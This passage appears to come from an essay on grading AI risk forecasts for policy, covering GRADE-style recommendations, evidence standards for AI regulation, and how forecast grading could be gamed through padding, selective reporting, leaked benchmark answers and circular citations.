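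### Replies from forecasters, and RAND's middle position

Some critics think that stating a probability claims more knowledge than anyone has. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten) answers that people already use the same words to express very different amounts of knowledge. People can say that vaccines don't cause autism and that drinking monkey blood doesn't either, but dozens of excellent studies support the first claim, while the only support for the second is that such a link would be strange. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a claim can ask. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that unique events can have probabilities, but they object to governments acting on AI risk probabilities.

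Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends using AI risk forecasts in policy, and discloses working for Metaculus. Hickman's best example of successful forecasting is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January, and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article denying that Russia would invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. That is an impressive record, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasting works for geopolitics. Hickman's example of nuclear escalation is closer to AI, because nuclear weapons have been used in only one war.

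Hickman also argues that numbers let people compare how they would change their minds. In one example, a doubter puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the doubter would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the doubter's starting estimate. Hickman doesn't mention this, but the inconsistency supports the argument for numbers, since nobody could have found it if the doubter had only said "negligible" and "more worried".

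Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on probabilities when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk and that some policies suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what the range is. If estimates of extinction are too unreliable to justify restrictions, estimates of how restrictions affect extinction are surely no better.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, want governments to treat AI forecasts as scenarios, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments would choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, then fund whatever is useful in most of them, such as staff who can test AI systems.

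Different policies would respond to different evidence. Security measures would depend on what AI systems can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers could wait for measurable effects on jobs, although governments would need to build the programmes in advance. Sarma and colleagues also suggest events that should prompt a review, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. If METR's latest trend continues, AI would reach a 50% success rate on two-week tasks around March 2027.

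This approach makes planning less sensitive to any single number, but planners still need probabilities. They use them to rule out scenarios such as an alien invasion and to decide how much to spend on the ones they keep.

### Why a low grade is not a low risk

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, distinguish three meanings of confidence in an estimate: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could move the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and rate AI extinction forecasts poorly on the first two. The third matters most when someone has to decide whether to act now or wait.

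Suppose two threats each have a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, in any unit, so each has an expected loss of 10. The first 1% comes from thousands of recorded cases, and further study won't change it. The second reflects ignorance, with a 10% chance that the real risk is 10% and a 90% chance that there is no risk. A precaution would remove either threat completely. The table shows the cheapest choice and its expected cost, ignoring the cost of any study.

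| Cost of the precaution | Will a study settle the question in time? | Well-supported 1% | Poorly supported 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | Act now: 6 | Act now: 6 |
| 6 | Yes | Act now: 6 | Wait, and act only if the risk is real: 0.6 |
| 15 | No | Accept the risk: 10 | Accept the risk: 10 |
| 15 | Yes | Accept the risk: 10 | Wait, and act only if the risk is real: 1.5 |

The quality of the evidence behind an estimate affects the choice only if more information is coming. In that case, an estimate with weaker evidence is a reason to wait and pay for research, but never a reason to ignore the threat.

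Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose a share *f* of the second threat's danger comes before the study ends. If the precaution costs 6, waiting costs about 10*f* + 0.6, which is less than acting now only if *f* is below 54%. This also assumes that the precaution will still work later. If it won't, the official has to decide now, based on the 1% estimate.

Friedman and Zeckhauser discuss such a decision in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. In spring 2011, estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranged from 30–40% to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. They argue that an adviser can always reduce such a range to one figure. That figure is enough for someone who must decide immediately, but someone who can wait also needs to know how much it might change.

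There is evidence that waiting may bring little information about the risk of extinction from AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which concerned experts and sceptical forecasters spent 25 to 100 hours each on their disagreement. The median pair was 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they could find that settles by 2030 would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of that gap.

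This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both sides could learn a great deal and move in the same direction, leaving the gap unchanged. People may also misjudge how they will react to events. Still, an official who delays a precaution because the estimates have low grades should be able to say what new information will arrive and when.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

Medicine has rules for acting on low grades. GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A strong recommendation means nearly everyone would be best served by following it, and governments can usually adopt it as policy. A weak one means the benefits probably outweigh the harms, but many people could reasonably choose otherwise, so policymakers should expect substantial debate. The strength depends on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, people's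 values and the cost.

Low certainty normally leads to a weak recommendation. The GRADE Handbook lists five exceptions, all cases where a panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. The last column of the table is an illustration.

| Situation | Medical example | Strong advice | Fit to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of benefit when life is in danger | Oseltamivir, an antiviral drug, for avian flu | For the treatment | Poor: the patient is certainly ill, but the danger from AI is in dispute |
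| Weak evidence of benefit, strong evidence of harm or high cost | Head-to-toe scans to look for cancer | Against | Possible for halting all AI development, if its costs are well established |
| Weak evidence that two options work equally well, strong evidence that one is less harmful | Antibiotics instead of radiation or surgery for an early stomach lymphoma | For the less harmful option | Rare: strong evidence about harm is scarce |
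| Strong evidence that two options work equally well, weak evidence that one is harmful | Avoiding some newer blood thinners in pregnancy | Against the riskier option | Good for choosing between two equally capable AI systems |
| Strong evidence of modest benefit, weak evidence of possible catastrophe | No testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against | Good for dangerous uses with small benefits |

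People who want to halt AI development might appeal to the first exception. But MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* also requires that the treatment's harms not be prohibitive and that its extra cost be small, and a halt would have trouble meeting those conditions.

Supporters of a halt could appeal more plausibly to the last exception, because they fear a possible catastrophe. But that exception requires the benefits to be modest, and people who expect AI to cure diseases think its benefits are enormous. Opponents of a halt can appeal to the second exception, which supports strong advice against a costly measure whose benefit is uncertain. The dispute then depends on how large AI's benefits are and how bad it would be to lose them, which a P(doom) doesn't measure.

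The exceptions are more useful for narrow decisions. Giving an AI system unsupervised control of nuclear weapons would save little time and might be catastrophic, so a panel could strongly advise against it without agreeing on any probability.

GRADE also lets a panel recommend using a treatment only in research if the evidence is insufficient, more research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and that research is worth its cost. An AI counterpart would let developers test a system under supervision but not release it. It may be hard for research to greatly reduce uncertainty about extinction, but it is easier for a specific danger that testers can measure, such as a system's ability to help with cyberattacks.

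Exceptions can become routine. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, examined eight Irish national guidelines and found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations had low-certainty, very low-certainty or no evidence behind them. Of the 78 that had some evidence, a little over 70% fitted one of the five exceptions, mostly the one for life-threatening situations. None of the guidelines named the exception it was using, and none of the recommendations fitted the exception for possible catastrophe.

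The pattern extends beyond Ireland. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* covers 7,582 recommendations by American medical societies, and three-quarters of the strong ones had weaker evidence than their strength implied. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* compares guidelines that used GRADE with guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine. The reviewers judged strong advice on weak evidence appropriate in 91 of 104 cases in the GRADE guidelines, but in only 19 of 504 in the traditional Chinese medicine guidelines. A panel that gives strong advice about AI on weak evidence should therefore have to name the exception it is relying on, so that others can check whether it applies.

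### How much evidence regulators should wait for

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" AI policy to address it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until people understood the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

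Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence needed to meet it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

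They propose 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had adopted most of them at least in part, and Britain had only one, a government AI institute.

They also argue that demands for more evidence have often served industries that wanted delay. They quote a doctor's 1965 testimony to the US Congress about tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, both of which sound much like current arguments about AI. Five of the 17 people behind the 2024 article had company ties that it didn't disclose. A later note acknowledged that some had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

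The undisclosed ties are a fair reason to check the article's argument more closely. The comparison with tobacco and climate change is weaker, because in both cases the warnings proved right. A fair test would also count the warnings that proved wrong, and how often people demanded the same kind of evidence for those.

The interests of whoever supplies evidence matter whichever side is right. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines evidence submitted to American regulators in public comments. It distinguishes "issue advocates", whose evidence narrows the options to the policy they favour, from "honest brokers", whose evidence widens them. A regulator who waits for more evidence may just get more of it from issue advocates.

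Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their measures. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to take the most demanding measures. That is less reassuring for small companies. Sarma and colleagues warn that compliance costs can favour large incumbents over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the research that is never done. The second objection is that reporting rules would lead to stricter ones later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers.

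The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also call for a registry, monitoring and incident reports, though they don't say what regulators should do about them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond faster to new evidence. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether companies should have to disclose what they know.

Disclosure rules would serve the same purpose as the study in the example of the two threats. Their value depends on how much they reveal and how soon, and AI companies probably hold evidence that outside forecasters can't get by waiting. This makes the case for disclosure rules stronger than the case for delay, even for an official who gives every extinction estimate the lowest grade.

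## How a grading scheme could be gamed, and the safeguards

If officials and editors start to rely on grades, some people will look for easy ways to earn good ones. Most of the tricks have precedents on forecasting platforms, on AI leaderboards and in medical journals, though not everyone who benefits from them intends to cheat.

### Padding a track record

Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, answer the same 50 questions about AI. Ann's average Brier score is 0.20 and Ben's is 0.16, so Ben did better. Ann then answers 150 more questions about events with a 1% chance, such as a large AI company closing within the month, and says 1% each time. Her expected score on each is 0.0099.

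| How the scores are compared | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average over every question each person answered | 0.057 | 0.160 |
| Average over the 50 questions both answered | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Average over all 200, with the crowd's 1% filling Ben's gaps | 0.057 | 0.047 |

Ann now has a far better average without learning anything about AI, and 14 easy questions would have been enough to overtake Ben. Comparing the two only on questions both answered removes the whole gain. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, suggest the third method, which treats people who skip a question as if they had given the crowd's median forecast. This method also puts Ben ahead, but including the 150 questions on which the two agree shrinks his lead from 0.04 to 0.01.

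Plain averages also discourage people from answering hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average score of *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question whose true probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if they know that probability exactly. Ben's average of 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8, so Ben should skip questions with probabilities between 20% and 80%. A forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen Ben's average whatever happened. Many of the most useful questions about AI milestones have probabilities between 20% and 80%.

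The ForecastBench benchmark subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score, so that forecasters who answered different questions can be compared. The comparison is only as accurate as those estimates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that this adjusted Brier score was the official measure until March 2026, when an index based on it replaced it.

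Another adjustment, standardizing scores within each question, would make matters worse. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasters' written reasons, subtracts each forecaster's score on a question from the average and divides by the standard deviation. This is reasonable for research, but as a public score it would reward false certainty. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 0%, the tenth gains 3 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 3 if it does. Someone who believes 1% can therefore expect to gain about 2.9 points by saying 0%.

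Flawed rules like this have been used in practice. In 2021 the public platform Good Judgment Open weighted each forecast by the share of the question's life that it covered, and a question that settled early counted in full. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year. The forecast with the best expected score for those two weeks was 74%, because an early "yes" would count in full, while being wrong for two weeks out of 52 would barely affect the score. Questions of the form "Will AI do this before 2030?" have the same structure.

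Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during a US government tournament, where other participants voted against fixing it. Weighting each question by how much of its planned duration had passed when it resolved, as Metaculus does, would fix the flaw. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of its public platform, so a grader who accepts that title as a track record is also accepting the scoring rule. The title is still evidence of skill, since superforecasters' median forecasts were 35–72% more accurate than any rival team's in the original tournament, and Sempere and Lawsen think the flaw could explain 10–20% at most.

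Prizes for the top few places also encourage forecasters to distort their answers. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulation of a five-question tournament with 30 rivals, a perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time by answering honestly and 17.3% of the time by distorting two answers. Where points accumulate, forecasters can rank highly by answering many questions, even without much skill. One of Sempere and Lawsen, who was among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the crowd's forecast on every question.

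### Publishing the best of many tries

A forecaster can also make many forecasts and cite only the ones that proved right. AI companies have done something similar with models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on the chatbot ranking LM Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. LM Arena let a few companies do this without publishing the scores of the variants they dropped. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

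The tuned Llama 4 model that Meta entered ranked second, while the version the public could download ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LM Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that they were changing their policies. Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving Meta to found a company, that "Results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the model on test questions.

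Hidden tries matter less when the variants tested are similar. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that testing 27 variants of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes, is equivalent to 5 to 19 independent tries. Even so, if no variant is really better than its rival, 5 independent tries have a 23% chance of producing at least one result that passes the usual 5% significance test, and 19 have a 62% chance.

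Outsiders rarely know how many attempts were made, so Yang and Chen calculate how many there could have been before a published result stopped being convincing. A grader could do the same for a forecaster's record. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 for luck to be an implausible explanation. If the better record is the best of ten independent ones, the required gap rises to about 0.028.

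A forecaster can get an outstanding record through luck by making many forecasts depend on one guess. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who picks the winner of a 50/50 presidential election and makes every other political forecast fit that result. This forecaster has about a 50% chance of an outstanding score. Someone with two accounts could back a different candidate with each and be sure that one account would get such a score.

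### Questions whose answers have leaked

Epoch AI's survey and the *AI 2027* forecasters both used the SWE-bench Verified software test to check their predictions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original bug fix, or specific details of the problem, for at least some tasks, because their training data included them. OpenAI also had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and judged 59.4% of them flawed, mostly because the tests rejected correct solutions.

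The leak raises scores and the flawed tests lower them, so a forecaster could predict the score correctly and still be wrong about how well AI writes software. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. A grader should check whether a benchmark still measured the relevant skill when the forecasting question resolved.

Tests of AI forecasters can also leak the answers, because researchers often use events that have already happened rather than wait months for new ones. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no" from the fact that the question is already settled. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way.

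Search engines also leak information about later events, even when a search is limited to earlier pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about US politics, although the date became politically important only in 2021. A grader can avoid all these problems by counting only forecasts recorded before the event, but this requires the months of waiting that the researchers wanted to avoid.

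### Making one opinion look like several

If the errors of AI researchers have a correlation of 0.1, a survey of 1,000 of them provides as much information as 9.9 independent opinions. Three such surveys of the same community provide as much as 10.0 together, but a grader who treats them as separate evidence will count about 30. Meta-analyses in medicine have the same problem when they pool largely the same trials. The problem can also arise with citations. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* found that five of the six most-cited researchers on whether swimming pools cause childhood asthma worked in one research group.

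People can easily treat forecasts that share sources as independent evidence without meaning to mislead. Sarma and colleagues call surveys, prediction markets and computing models independent approaches, and say that the shift to earlier dates across all three strengthens the signal. The calculations differ, but the forecasters share many of their sources.

A number can also look confirmed because people keep citing it. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces one claim about irrigation and food through 764 documents, and another about irrigation and water through 2,926. It follows the citations back and counts the trails that end in a document that gives no source for the claim or doesn't contain it. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* examines 51 studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Surgeons who believed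 in the operation cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned it received only two citations.

AI estimates can be circular in a similar way. The language models probably got their 10% from published expert polls. Paleka and colleagues warn that AI forecasters may also copy human forecasters. People had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, so an AI system that agreed with them may have read their odds.

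Sometimes the source itself is fake. In 2017 an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the singer Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. Shares in the senator's re-election on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63.

Graders can look for the document that first produced a number and rate only that. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes software that would trace any claim to its origin and flag circular citations. *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* describes a narrower tool for medical research, which finds people who receive suspiciously many citations from individual papers. This can be a sign of a citation ring or a reviewer demanding citations. The tool identifies cases to investigate but doesn't prove misconduct.

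### Hidden funders and borrowed rigour

Funders can escape an incentives rating by paying through someone else, as OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath through Epoch AI showed. Drug companies have hired writers to draft papers that academics then signed, which hid both the company's funding and its part in the writing. Graders therefore need to ask where the money originally came from and who wrote the first draft. Some organisations won't be able to trace the money because they mix grants from many donors.

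A forecaster can earn a better method rating by adding mathematics to a guess. Suppose someone feels that the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 10%. They can divide the scenario into five steps, give each a 63% chance, and multiply to get 9.9%. They can then put a range around each figure, run ten thousand simulations and publish a chart. With 75% for each step, the answer would be 24%, and nobody could show that 63% was the better figure. A grader can detect this by asking which inputs anyone has measured.

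Honest forecasters can fool themselves the same way, as the assumed growth curve behind *AI 2027* showed.

Admitting doubt can also win unearned trust. Writers on AI risk forums often begin with an "epistemic status", a note saying how sure they are. The journalist Ezra Klein has complained that a modest figure at the top of a long, forceful argument may make readers think the writer is unusually careful and believe everything that follows. This is Klein's impression rather than an experimental finding, but the worry is reasonable because a careless writer can add the same note just as easily. A note on what recently changed the writer's mind, and what would change it again, is harder to fake.

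### Gaming by graders

A grader who dislikes an estimate can keep looking for faults until they find one. Forethought suggests a "flip test" for bias in AI systems, which swaps the organisation or ideology attached to a position and keeps everything else the same. A similar test would work on human graders. Two graders could receive the same write-up, except that one copy gives a 0.5% risk and the other gives 20%. Any consistent difference in their grades would be bias. The estimates would have to be invented, since graders would recognise famous ones.

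Graders can also choose the criteria after seeing who would win. For instance, whether the 2022 tournament ranks above the AI Futures timeline depends on the rule for combining ratings. The same problem arises outside AI risk. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) compares methods of forecasting demand on an online marketplace and finds that the unit of analysis had more effect on which method won than any difference between the methods did.

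The choice of questions can matter just as much. Suppose events of some kind happen 10% of the time, and a forecaster who knows only this says 10% for each. An organiser then picks cases so that their real chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is now 0.243 worse than the best possible, by a formula in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), while someone who always says 50% is only 0.083 worse. The organiser may also bias the questions unintentionally. Paleka and colleagues point out that people who write questions from old news reports get a biased set, because newspapers mostly cover things that happened.

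Calls for better evidence can be used to delay action, as Casper and colleagues argue the tobacco industry's were. A grading scheme would give such calls an official form. Under GRADE's unmodified rules, no estimate of the risk of extinction from AI can be graded above "very low", so an official who promises to act only on "moderate" evidence would never have to act. Campaigners could use the same tactic against a company by demanding "high" certainty that its model is safe. Anyone who sets a minimum grade should have to say what evidence would meet it, who could produce that evidence, and by when.

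### What each safeguard stops and costs

| Safeguard | Stops | Doesn't stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering forecasts in advance | Vague wording, lost misses | Extra accounts under other names | Writing exact questions |
| Scoring on shared questions | Padding with easy questions | Copying the crowd | Forecasters must answer questions they didn't choose |
| Two independent graders, with disagreements published | One grader's bias or carelessness | A bias both share | About twice the work |
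| Publishing the profile as well as the total | Hiding a weak rating in an average | Readers doing their own averaging | More to read |
| Appeals | Factual mistakes | Pressure from well-staffed organisations | Staff time and delay |
| Audits | False claims about private data | Auditors' dependence on access | The highest |

A scheme with little money should start with the first two safeguards, because they leave graders the least room for judgement. Registration works only if nobody can withdraw a forecast later. Similarly, Singh and colleagues ask LM Arena to publish every submitted score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Forethought would track who deletes old statements and who makes interesting claims, since a pure accuracy score would reward people for making dull claims. It estimates that using AI to assess one person's record would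 cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

Forethought would score a vague claim by averaging over its plausible meanings. That is generous to vague forecasters, who would usually get partial credit for one meaning or another. It would be better to leave such claims unscored and publish how many there were.

For grading by people, the most developed proposal is Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. The frameworks are AI companies' policies for keeping catastrophic risks acceptable, and the rubric grades them from A to F on seven criteria. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply it:

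- **A survey**, ideally of more than 20 independent experts, is the cheapest, but a fixed questionnaire can miss important context.
- **A Delphi study** lets experts grade, see one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them and grade again. It takes longer, and people may follow the most prominent member instead of the best argument.
- **An audit** gives graders confidential documents and interviews with staff. It takes the most time, and it fails if the company doesn't cooperate.

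All three need people who know the field, and many of those people have published their own AI estimates. A panel should therefore publish its members' estimates, along with their first and final grades. Meeting in pairs to reach a consensus didn't make GRADE raters more reliable, so the discussion may not be worth the time. Audits are worth the expense when a forecast depends on private data, as the AI Futures Project's November dates did.

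Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, but they expect readers to average the seven criteria anyway. As a possible remedy, they offer a formula that multiplies three weighted category scores. The weights would not affect the ranking, because tripling the weight on one category triples every company's overall score. To make a category count for more, the formula would have to raise its score to a power. Multiplying does have one advantage over averaging, because a very low score in one category lowers the whole grade much more.

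Outside criticism has already worked as an informal appeal, most clearly in titotal's critique of the AI Futures model. A formal appeals process would mostly attract complaints from people who received low grades and have the staff to contest them, so grades would drift upward. To prevent that, graders should let anyone appeal, accept requests to lower a grade as well as raise it, and publish every request with their response.
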